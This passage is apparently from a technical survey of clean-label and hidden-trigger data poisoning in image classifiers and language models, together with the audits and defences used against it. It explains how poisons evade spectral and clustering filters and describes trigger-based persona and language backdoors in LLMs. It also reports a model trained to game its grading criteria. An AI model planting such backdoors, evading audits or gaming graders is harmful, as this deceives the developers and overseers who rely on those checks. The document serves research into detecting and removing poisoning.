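Even with 100,000 clean sequences, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisons to learn the backdoor. Gemma-3-4b learned it without any clean data once there were about 50,000 poisons, which the regression does not explain. The experiments covered only a small digit classifier and two small language models, which were fine-tuned nearly always with LoRA.

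As in the other number experiments, the poisons pass as clean-label. They are not hidden-trigger, because every poisoned prompt contains the trigger, "Michael", but the training text contains no German.

### Selecting examples without changing them

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, planted behaviours without writing or altering a single example. They started from an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a better response r⁺ and a worse one r⁻. For a behaviour described by an instruction s, such as "always respond in Spanish", they gave each example the score

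[log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The score is high if the instruction makes a model favour the better response more than it does without the instruction. Suppose the log-probabilities are −50 for the better response and −52 for the worse one, and the instruction raises them to −48 and −51.5. The gap grows from 2 to 3.5, so the score is 1.5. Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the examples with the highest scores and trained a student on them without the instruction.

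The student model answered in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish. The same method produced a fondness for a particular animal and the persona of an evil ruler. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture about the work, adds that the researchers first removed examples directly related to the behaviour.

The explanation relies on a model's log-probabilities being nearly linear, meaning that log P(r | s, p) is approximately the inner product of one vector for the instruction s and another for the prompt p and response r. Each instruction corresponds to a direction, and most examples point very slightly towards or away from it. Suppose that every selected example has a component of 0.01 along the Spanish direction and an unrelated random component of length 1. The sum of 100 such examples has a cosine of about 0.1 with that direction, while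 the sum of 10,000 has a cosine of about 0.71. Real examples are not random in this way. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that selection works better on preference data than on ordinary fine-tuning data because preference data covers more diverse directions.

Unlike the number sequences, the selected data also works on students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes the same contrast and reports that, in its own tests, selected examples strengthened the intended trait more than a random sample of the dataset did. The theory predicts transfer across model families if different models represent the same text by similar vectors.

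The examples are clean-label in the strongest sense because the attacker changes neither the text nor the original preferences. The attack has no trigger, so "hidden-trigger" doesn't apply. The student trained only on the selected subset, so the method would suit an attacker who publishes or curates a dataset, but not one who can only add a few examples to someone else's.

### Inductive backdoors

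In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described the inductive backdoor, in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data and the model infers both by generalising. Suppose the training examples pair prompts about Rome with answers in Italian and prompts about Madrid with answers in Spanish. A model that learned the general rule might answer prompts about Paris in French, even if no training example contains French or the word "Paris". Such a backdoor is hidden-trigger by definition, but it is clean-label only if the training examples have good answers.

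Models can infer a broad behaviour from narrow examples. Clarke and colleagues recount that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 outdated names from an 1838 book, and the model took on a 19th-century persona in answers unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open models, but Clarke and colleagues strengthened it with clean data. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which "Michael" asked for a bird and got an outdated name, the persona appeared in 8.1% of answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got current names raised this to 71.9%, according to an automated judge that they found lenient.

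These poisons come close to clean-label, because an outdated name is still a defensible answer to a request for a kind of bird. But neither experiment planted an inductive backdoor, because the original had no trigger and the later one included the trigger in its training data.

Clarke and colleagues also have some evidence that models generalise from one trigger to another. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, under an instruction to treat passing the grading script as its only goal. The other 80% of the data were ordinary answers under a normal instruction. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the grading instruction and 4.5% under the normal one. Under a similar but unseen instruction, the rate was 9.5%, up from 5.0% before training. However, this new trigger resembled the old one, and an inductive backdoor requires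 the model to work out a trigger from a rule. Answers written to game the grading criteria would also be hard to pass off as correct.

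## Why label checks and dataset audits miss the poisons

A dataset audit is a check of training data for bad examples. Most automated audits score every example, then delete those with extreme scores or pass them to a reviewer. This works only if poisons score differently from clean examples. The wrong label on a dirty-label poison affects both its loss and its position in feature space, so an attacker who keeps the labels correct weakens several audits at once. Some clean-label poisons can still be detected. In one set of experiments, a standard filter worked better on clean-label poisons than on mislabelled ones.

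### Label inspection and high losses

A reviewer can easily spot a frog labelled "bird", but few developers can afford to pay someone to look at every image. Turner and colleagues narrowed the search to the 300 images with the highest loss, which included about 20 of their 100 mislabelled poisons. That is about 33 times as many as the 0.6 that a random 300 of the 50,000 images would contain on average.

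If a frog is mislabeled "bird" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. If the classifier gives the same label a probability of 0.95 for a real bird, the loss is 0.05. Stamping a small patch on the bird hardly changes its loss, and a Narcissus trigger would usually lower it, because the trigger makes the image look more like a bird to a model.

The search might also find Turner and colleagues' own poisons. The perturbations that make them hard to classify often transfer between models, so these images may have a high loss under the auditor's classifier too. But the reviewer would see a bird labelled "bird", which looks like one of the many difficult pictures in any dataset, although a visible patch might still reveal the attack. Turner and colleagues ran the search only on mislabelled poisons, so they did not measure how many of their correctly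 labelled ones it would find.

Computing the loss with the victim's own model doesn't help, because that model has learned the trigger and so fits the poisons well. To prevent this, the auditor would have to remove the trigger, which requires knowing what it is.

Software that checks labels has the same weakness, and it can also miss labels that are wrong. Xu and colleagues, whose attack changes labels but not images, tested it against CleanLab, a program that uses a model's predicted probabilities to find likely labelling errors. The mislabelled images got confidence scores at least as high as those of many clean images, and CleanLab did not isolate them. Xu and colleagues limit this result to the model, data and settings they tested.

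Abbasi and colleagues recommend auditing labels to defend against dirty-label attacks and auditing a model's internal representations to defend against clean-label ones. They also warn that clean-label poisons can defeat simple representation audits, such as plain spectral filters.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the best-known filter of this kind. It works on one class at a time:

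1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Compute the features φ(xᵢ) of every image with a given label, and their average m.
3. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which these features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the differences φ(xᵢ) − m.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((φ(xᵢ) − m)·v)².
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender expects, and train a new network from scratch.

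To see why this can work, suppose that poisons make up a share ε of the class and that their average features differ from those of the clean images by a vector Δ. Mixing the two groups adds

ε(1 − ε)·‖Δ‖²

to the variance along the line between their averages. If this exceeds the natural variation in every direction, v points roughly along that line and the poisons get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that some threshold separates the groups almost completely if

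‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

With ε = 10%, the averages have to be about 8σ apart. *Checkerboard* uses 20 poisons in a class of 5,000 in one of its main tests, so ε is 0.4% and the required distance is about 39σ. At a distance of 8σ, the poisons add 5.8σ² to the variance when ε is 10% but only 0.26σ² when ε is 0.4%, an increase that natural variation can easily hide. A small poison budget therefore makes this audit harder even if the labels are wrong.

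Mislabelled poisons can be very far from the clean images in their class. An airplane labelled "bird" has the features of both an airplane and the trigger. Tran and colleagues attribute the strong signal in the features to the changed label. In one of their experiments, adding poisoned airplanes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the next largest only from 1,116 to 1,207.

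They tested eight combinations of classes and triggers in their main CIFAR-10 experiments. With 500 poisons, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time before filtering. The filter left at most seven of the 500, and after retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class to increase the natural variation. It failed on raw pixels, so it needs the network's features.

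A correctly labelled bird with a stamp on it differs from other birds mainly in the stamp, so Δ will often be smaller. A hidden-trigger poison doesn't even contain the trigger. Developers still use the method in defences such as *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which assumes that a trigger gives all the poisons a consistent feature.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two groups instead of one unusual direction. They train a network on the suspect data, take the activations of its last hidden layer and compress them to ten numbers per example. They then divide each class into two clusters so as to minimise

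Σ ‖zᵢ − m(i)‖²

where zᵢ is the compressed list for example i and m(i) is the average of its cluster.

This algorithm, 2-means, always returns two clusters, even for a perfectly clean class. Chen and colleagues therefore propose three ways to judge them:

- **Size.** A cluster is suspicious if it is no larger than the share of the class an attacker could have poisoned. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
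- **Fit.** The silhouette score of an example is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the other. Clean classes averaged at most 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored higher, but two of the ten did not.
- **Reclassification.** The auditor trains a new model without the cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. If more of them go to some other class than to their own label, the auditor treats the cluster as poisoned.

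Reclassification was the most reliable. The clustering itself separated dirty-label poisons from clean examples with nearly 100% accuracy on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, in tests where the poisons made up at least about a tenth of the target class.

Chen and colleagues explain that mislabelled poisons still resemble their source class, which the model has to keep distinguishing from the target class. A clean-label attack removes this difference. Reclassification is in effect a label check, since a new model trained without the stamped birds will normally still classify them as birds, and the cluster will pass. Perturbations that also make the new model misclassify the birds could be an exception. Clustering can also miss a small number of poisons, because separating two natural kinds of bird may reduce the sum of squares far more than isolating 20 poisons would.

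Clustering can also fail when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that, on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean images don't separate well in feature space when the trigger is a single pixel.

### Tests on hidden-trigger attacks

Saha and colleagues ran the spectral filter on the class that contained their hidden-trigger poisons, although a real defender would not know which class to check. Each target class contained 800 clean pictures and 100 poisons, and the filter removed the 135 pictures with the highest scores. It removed none of the poisons in eight of the ten pairs of classes, and 55 and 8 of the 100 in the other two.

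Saha and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to poisons and clean images not being separated in feature space. That can't be the whole reason, because the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs, removing fewer than the 15 poisons that deleting 135 images at random would remove on average. In those pairs, the poisons must have been unusually close to the class average along the direction of greatest variation, whereas the filter assumes they are unusually far from it.

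Souri and colleagues tested both filters on Sleeper Agent. They used 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, removed whatever each filter flagged, and trained a second network on the remaining training data.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Spectral signatures | 37% | 90% |
| Activation clustering | 15% | 72% |

Clustering nearly stopped the attack, but accuracy fell by 20 points, which suggests that clustering also removed many clean images. This may explain some of the drop in attack success, because a network trained without much of the target class's data will predict that class less often. Deleting the same number of images at random in a separate run would have helped measure this effect.

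The spectral filter probably removed most of the poisons, even though the attack still succeeded 37% of the time. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 25% of the time with 50 poisons and 50% with 100, so a 37% rate corresponds to about 75. If the surviving poisons were about as effective as a set made at that size, the filter removed some 85% of them. This estimate is rough, and the success rate itself has an uncertainty of ten percentage points, but it suggests that an audit that finds most of the poisons may still leave a usable backdoor.

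### Traces that filters do find

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence that clean-label poisons can leave clear traces. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, they tested several filters on CIFAR-10 against dirty-label attacks and against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, with and without adversarial perturbation. The table gives the retrained models' accuracy on triggered test images for the clean-label attacks, which should be about 86% without a backdoor.

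| Clean-label attack | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbed, fewer poisons | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| Perturbed, more poisons | 42% | 51% | 86% |
| Not perturbed, fewer poisons | 72% | 73% | 83% |
| Not perturbed, more poisons | 52% | 57% | 72% |

Spectral signatures almost completely undid the perturbed attacks. On four dirty-label attacks, which should have suited the method best, it raised accuracy to 78% in one case and left accuracy at 31% or less in the other three. Clustering did poorly against nearly every attack.

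The common claim that spectral filters catch wrongly labelled poisons and miss correctly labelled ones is therefore too simple. The filters likely do well on perturbed poisons because the model never learns to recognise these images by their content. Their features then mostly reflect its response to the trigger, which all the poisons share. The weaker results without perturbation fit this explanation. The poor dirty-label results are harder to reconcile with those of Tran and colleagues, who took all the poisons in an attack from a single source class and used a different network.

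Feature-collision poisons have a different weakness. A frog image with the features of an airplane sits among airplanes in feature space, so its nearest neighbours carry a different label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes a nearest-neighbour filter designed against feature collision and the convex polytope attack. The filter compares an image's label with its neighbours' labels rather than with what a person sees in the image.

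Other filters measure what an example does to the model. PoisonSpot, a 2025 filter designed specifically for clean-label backdoors, tracks how each training example influences sensitive parameters. *Checkerboard* found that it missed most of the 20 poisons on CIFAR-10. Clean images scored from 0.4 to 0.95, a range wide enough to hide the poisons, and the filter also raised many false alarms. Beatrix, which examines correlations between features, also failed, because the poisons overlapped with clean images of the target class.

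False alarms matter more when there are fewer poisons. Suppose a filter catches all 20 poisons in a class of 5,000 images and wrongly flags only 1% of the clean ones. It flags about 70 images, of which about 50 are clean. If the auditor doesn't know the target class and checks all ten classes, the filter raises about 500 false alarms.

Yet an auditor who suspected the same checkerboard trigger could easily find it by subtracting the average brightness of the pixels on the pattern's dark squares from the average on its light squares. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the difference should be close to zero for a clean picture. A pattern that adds 10 steps to the light squares and subtracts 10 from the dark ones shifts it by about 20. However, the auditor has to guess the trigger's shape to run this test.

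### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every filter needs some such guess, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature that happens to predict a class. They pasted computer-generated hats on cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards predicting "cat". A filter that flags hats on cats should, on the same grounds, flag any uncommon feature that goes with one class.

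Some features work as triggers even though nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, including small patches that fool models trained on clean data.

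These examples show that no audit can find every possible trigger by looking at the dataset alone. Many triggers do look unnatural, though. A checkerboard of alternating pixels, for instance, works because photographs rarely contain one. The examples therefore leave open how well a filter with reasonable assumptions will do against the attacks that people actually use.

Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the average output of models on examples with a certain feature, when exactly k other training examples have it. A higher output means that the model favours the example's label more. The strength of the feature is

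s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For a working backdoor with p poisons, g(p) is much higher than g(0). The increases s(0), s(1), …, s(p − 1) add up to this difference, so at least one of them must be fairly large.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of the data. From these they calculated how much each training example raised or lowered a model's output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly raised the output on one another, and usually deleted the 10% of the data that appeared in such groups most often. This raised accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

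The assumption initially failed in one of the eight datasets. That dataset contained so many poisons that half of them were enough to teach the model the trigger fully. Adding one more therefore had no effect, and the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this, but the researchers diagnosed the problem by comparing their estimates with the known poisons, which a defender cannot do.

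A filter called inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisons don't help the model with clean examples. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks can violate this assumption and evade the filter, but in their tests it removed both perturbed attacks almost completely. It was less effective on the unperturbed ones.

None of these experiments included a hidden trigger. The definition of strength counts the training examples that contain the feature, and no training examples contain a hidden trigger. The faint patterns in the poisons might still count as a separate feature, but it is unknown whether the method would find them.

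### Text that looks harmless one example at a time

For language models, an audit often means that a person or another model reads the examples one by one. This can catch an insult, a wrong answer or an odd trigger word, but not an effect that comes from a slight tendency across thousands of individually unremarkable examples.

Suppose a measurable property of the text, such as a preference for certain words, is 0.02 standard deviations higher on average in poisoned examples than in clean ones. If the property follows a normal distribution, the best possible guess about whether a single example is poisoned is right 50.4% of the time. The average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, so the shift is two standard errors. Over 100,000 examples, it is more than six. An auditor who measured the right property and compared the whole dataset with a clean reference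 could notice the shift, but would still not know which examples to delete.

Liu and colleagues' results on subliminal learning are consistent with this, since their score predicted the effect of large groups of examples much better than the effect of single examples. The BITE attack likewise shows up in word counts across a dataset, even if each edited sentence reads normally.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that poisoned fine-tuning data can change a language model's attitudes even after a defender who knows exactly how the attack works has filtered the data. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. The filters could detect more obvious poisoning, since versions with no special knowledge of the attack caught every example in a standard dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. Spectral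 signatures and activation clustering also failed to stop the paper's attack.

Most of these experiments used training sets made up entirely of poisoned examples, which requires more control over the training data than an attacker usually has. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers could notice a pattern.

### What records of origin can add

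An audit can show that a label is wrong, that an image is unusual or that two datasets differ, but a clean result means only that any poisons in the data don't have the property the audit measures.

Records of origin show who supplied an example, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. A developer can store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one pixel does, so a mismatch would reveal that someone altered an image after collection. If the developer finds one poison, the records also make it possible to remove everything else from the same supplier, including poisons that no filter would flag. The developer can also use the records to cap the share of a class that comes from any one source, which limits the poison budget of an attacker who controls only that source.

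If an attacker alters photographs before uploading them, the hashes in the records of origin will still match, because the files haven't changed since the upload. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these records with audits of whole datasets and of the trained model. They tested only filters and model audits, however, so the value of the records in practice remains unmeasured.

Records would have to cover how examples were chosen as well as what they contain. If an attacker only selects examples from an ordinary dataset, as Aden-Ali and colleagues did, every file will match its original hash and come from a legitimate source, so only a record of the selection could reveal the attack.

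## Defences during and after training

Besides filtering the data, developers can change how the model trains so that remaining poisons do less damage, or they can inspect and repair the finished model. Most of these defences reduce accuracy somewhat, and researchers tested many of them only on mislabelled poisons or targeted attacks.

### Dropping examples that don't fit

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta et al., 2019) proposed a nearest-neighbour filter for feature-collision poisons. The filter finds the k nearest neighbours of each training image in feature space and drops the image if its label isn't the most common among them.

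The value of k must be large enough that clean images outnumber poisons among a poison's nearest neighbours. Suppose 50 poisoned frogs all collide with one airplane in feature space, and each has the other 49 as its nearest neighbours. With k = 60, 49 of the 60 neighbours are labelled "frog" and the poison stays. With k = 200, up to 151 of the neighbours are airplanes, and the filter removes the poison. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to more than twice the number of poisons.

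A test of the filter used 16 sets of 50 poisons, and every set had succeeded against an undefended model. With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks worked afterwards. A simpler filter, which drops the images furthest from their class average, removed 395 of the poisons and stopped half of the attacks. The features came from a network trained only on clean data, and a developer starting from scratch on suspect data wouldn't have such a network.

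These were all targeted attacks. The neighbours of a bird image with a visible trigger would probably be other bird images, so the filter would keep it.

Gradient-matching poisons have unusual gradients, even though they don't have to be close to the target input in feature space. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) tracked these gradients as a model trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Early in training, the gradients of the effective poisons moved away from those of their class and towards that of the target input. They also became less similar to one another. The paper's defence, EPIC, trains normally for a short warm-up and then drops examples whose gradients are isolated. Dropping the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence instead removed more clean images and failed to eliminate the effective poisons.

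### Training methods that weaken poisons

Other defences keep all the data and limit what the model can learn from any one example. Souri and colleagues tested several against Sleeper Agent, their hidden-trigger attack, using 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

Mixup is a strong data augmentation that trains the model on blends of two images, such as 70% frog and 30% airplane, with the labels blended in the same proportions. This dilutes the perturbation in each poison. Mixup lowered the attack success rate from 85% to 70%, but the 70% figure has a standard error of 11 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

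Differentially private training was designed to stop a model from revealing individual training examples. It limits the length of each example's gradient and then adds random noise:

step direction = (1/B) · ( Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise )

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i, B is the batch size and C is the maximum length. If C is 1, a poison with a gradient of length 10 has no more influence than a clean image with a gradient of length 1. This should weaken Sleeper Agent in particular, because it picks images with long gradients. The attack's success rate fell to 13%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92% to 70%. Difficult clean images also have long gradients, so the model learns less from them.

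The formal privacy guarantee doesn't explain this result. Under that guarantee, apart from a small extra term, changing one example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, and changing n examples by at most e^(nε). With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can multiply the probability of a successful backdoor by at most about 2.7, but for 500 the limit is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be useful.

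Souri and colleagues tried adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255, a quarter of the attacker's limit, and the attack still succeeded 53% of the time.

The table lists three other defences. Anti-backdoor learning identifies the examples that the model learns fastest and makes the model unlearn them. Neuron pruning switches off neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. STRIP blends each test input with other images and rejects the input if the prediction stays too certain.

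| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 5 epochs of unlearning | 71% | 88% |
| Mixup | 70% | 91% |
| STRIP | 63% | 92% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 20 epochs of unlearning | 60% | 65% |
| Adversarial training | 53% | 89% |
| Neuron pruning, mild | 51% | 80% |
| Neuron pruning, stronger | 28% | 72% |
| Differentially private training | 13% | 70% |

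Every defence in the table that brought the attack success rate below 50% also lowered accuracy by at least 20 points. By comparison, filtering the data with spectral signatures brought the success rate down to 37% and lowered accuracy by only two points. Anti-backdoor learning may do badly because hidden-trigger poisons tend to be difficult images, which the model is unlikely to learn first.

### Cleaning the training images

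A developer can also try to erase the perturbations before training. One approach adds noise to every image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noisy images into clean ones. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), which concerns attacks at test time, explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content of the image.

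The noise needed to hide a perturbation completely is surprisingly large. Suppose that an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the defender adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise is four times as large as the shift in any one value. But someone who knows the pattern can add up the evidence from all the values, and the pattern then stands out by

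0.063 × √3,072 / 0.25 ≈ 14 standard deviations

Reducing this to one standard deviation would take noise of about 3.5, which would erase almost all of the picture. The method therefore relies on the diffusion model to restore what natural images contain and leave out the rest of the pattern.

PureGen cleans training data with either a diffusion model or an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to natural-looking images. It starts from the poisoned image and repeatedly samples nearby images that are likely under the model. Both versions are slow because diffusion models need hundreds of denoising steps per image and energy-based models have to compute gradients for every image.

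*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) proposes a successor that requires less computation. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of feature vectors and replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. A decoder then rebuilds the image from these entries. If the codebook contained only 0 and 1, for instance, a value of 0.2 would become 0 even after an attacker had raised it to 0.3. But raising a value from 0.45 to 0.55 would change the result from 0 to 1, so the method removes many small perturbations but not necessarily all. The changes it is meant to erase are more like a faint hidden-trigger perturbation than a bold patch, which is large enough that it might survive.

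### Searching a trained classifier for a trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern p that make the model assign clean images from other classes to t, while keeping the mask as small as possible:

minimise Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ·‖m‖₁

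A class that needs a much smaller mask than the others is suspicious. This test works best when the trigger is a small patch that affects images of every class. A Narcissus trigger covers the whole image. A Sleeper Agent trigger is meant to work on only one source class, so a search over images from all classes may not find it. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, the backdoored class never got a suspicious score.

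Some classes have strong natural features that a model recognises easily. A detector can mistake these features for a backdoor in a clean model, and they can hide the real target class in a poisoned one. To reduce this problem, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, search for inputs that the model assigns to a class even though they lack that class's natural features.

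Suppose a linear model has three features: one natural to cats, one natural to birds, and one produced by a trigger. Its weights are (5, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 3, 2) for "bird", the target class. A search over inputs of length 1 finds a highest score of 5 for "cat" and √13, or about 3.6, for "bird", so "cat" looks more suspicious. If the search excludes each class's own natural feature, the highest scores are 0 for "cat" and 2 for "bird".

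In a real network, Yang and colleagues estimate the natural features from about ten clean images per class and penalise inputs that resemble those features. They added this penalty to several detectors, and the best was MMBD, which searches for the input that gives a class the largest lead over all others. The table shows how often MMBD both detected a clean-label backdoor and identified the correct target class, across five runs on each of ten CIFAR-10 models per attack.

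| Attack | MMBD | MMBD with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-to-classify images | 30% | 76% |
| Reflection | 76% | 94% |
| Sine wave | 100% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 16% | 56% |

The share of audits that wrongly flagged a clean model fell from 14% to 4%. Narcissus remains the hardest to detect, perhaps because its trigger resembles the natural features that the penalty excludes. Resemblance may not be the whole reason, however, because the detector still succeeded at least 90% of the time when Yang and colleagues used parts of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog" in a dirty-label attack. They did not test any hidden-trigger attacks.

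They also found that correctly labelled poisons can help conceal a dirty-label backdoor. They started with 50 mislabelled images from one source class, then put the same trigger on correctly labelled images from other classes. This teaches the model to respond to the trigger only on the source class. With 150 of the correctly labelled images, the share of triggered images from other classes that the model misclassified as the target class fell from 54% to 12%, and the detection rate fell from 96% to 46%.

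### Removing a backdoor once the target class is known

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, look for the target class in the model's weights. They freeze the model and train a small LoRA adapter on clean images of each class in turn. If poisoning has already planted a shortcut to a class, they expect the adapter to need only a small change in a direction that the existing weights W support. They measure the size of the adapter's change ΔW and its alignment with W:

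E = ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ and C = ⟨W, ΔW⟩/(‖W‖·‖ΔW‖)

The method compares C and E across classes and picks the class with the best combination of high C and low E. A second test uses images generated from the model itself. If the two tests disagree, the method returns a short list of classes.

The method identified the correct class in 86.7% of dirty-label attacks that poisoned 20% of the data, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. When only 1% of the CIFAR-10 data was poisoned, its suspected classes included the correct one 42% of the time. It also wrongly flagged a quarter of clean models as backdoored.

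The Narcissus attack evaded every detector that Arazzi and Nocera tried, including their own. Before repair, it succeeded almost 100% of the time on all four networks. When they gave their repair method the correct target class, it removed most or all of the backdoor. The method normally reconstructs a trigger, adds it to clean images while keeping their true labels, and trains a small adapter on these images. If the reconstructed trigger covers most of the image, the method fine-tunes on clean data instead.

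| Network | Success rate after repair | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| VGG-19 | 0.2% | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| DenseNet | 8.7% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| Vision transformer | 0.0% | 52.0% | 38.0% |

The auditor can't avoid the detection problem by repairing all ten classes. Doing so lowered accuracy by 22 points on ResNet-18, and on VGG-19 it lowered accuracy by 13 points and left the attack's success rate at 100%.

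The short list is a partial solution because it contained the true target on three of the four networks. Arazzi and Nocera repaired each class on the list separately and kept the repair that made the attack fail. On ResNet-18, repairing the true target lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points, while repairing any of the other three classes had no effect. However, this check requires a way to activate the backdoor, and they assume in their threat model that the auditor has none.

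### Auditing language models

Text generators don't have a short list of classes to test, so an auditor has to find out both what the attacker planted and when it appears. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models by making them hallucinate. It adds noise to a picture so that the model relies more on words it tends to produce anyway, and amplifies the difference between the model's predictions for the noisy and original pictures. Across 100 pictures, a clean model hallucinates many different words, while a backdoored one keeps producing the attacker's word. The detector was over 90% accurate, but the main tests focused on attacks that change labels.

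Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, audit models for the kind of poisoning studied in *PoisonForge*, in which the model mentions a chosen item whenever it performs a certain task. The auditor needs the original model, the fine-tuned model and a list of possible tasks:

1. Give both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compare their probabilities for each next token.
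2. Keep the three tasks on which the models differ most.
3. Sample responses to these tasks from both models, and look for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the original model's.
4. Report poisoning if such a string appears in at least 60% of the responses to a task.

Sun and colleagues tested this audit on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack succeeded on 53 of them, meaning that the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses. The audit identified the right task for 45 of these 53 and for 11 of the other 55. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. It missed some attacks because the original model already used the planted word. One such attack made the model write poems about birds, which the original model also mentioned in its poems.

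The first two steps also reduce false alarms. When Sun and colleagues searched the responses to all 141 tasks instead of a short list, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also introduces repeated phrases. But the short list becomes less reliable if the fine-tuning data covers many of the tasks. The audit named the right task for eight of 12 models with 20 ordinary training tasks, but for at most two with 40 or 100. Keeping ten tasks on the short list restored the number to eight but required over three times as much text generation. If the attacker's task isn't on the auditor's list at all, the audit usually declares the model clean.

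Subliminal learning is harder to audit because the training text shows no sign of the trait, and earlier defences required the developer to know which trait to look for. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement for developers who have several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and compare the changes in the weights. The teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes from learning different tasks should vary.

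If Δⱼ is the change in the weights from dataset j, Δ̄ the average change and S the covariance of the changes, they estimate the direction of the trait as

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose four datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait direction and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along a skill direction at right angles to it. The average change, (1, 6), points mostly along the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16, and the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait.

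Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten tasks and teacher models with a strong preference for a certain animal. They estimated the trait from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. The right amount of correction removed the preference and preserved task performance. A much larger correction instead made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, which is useful for identifying the trait.

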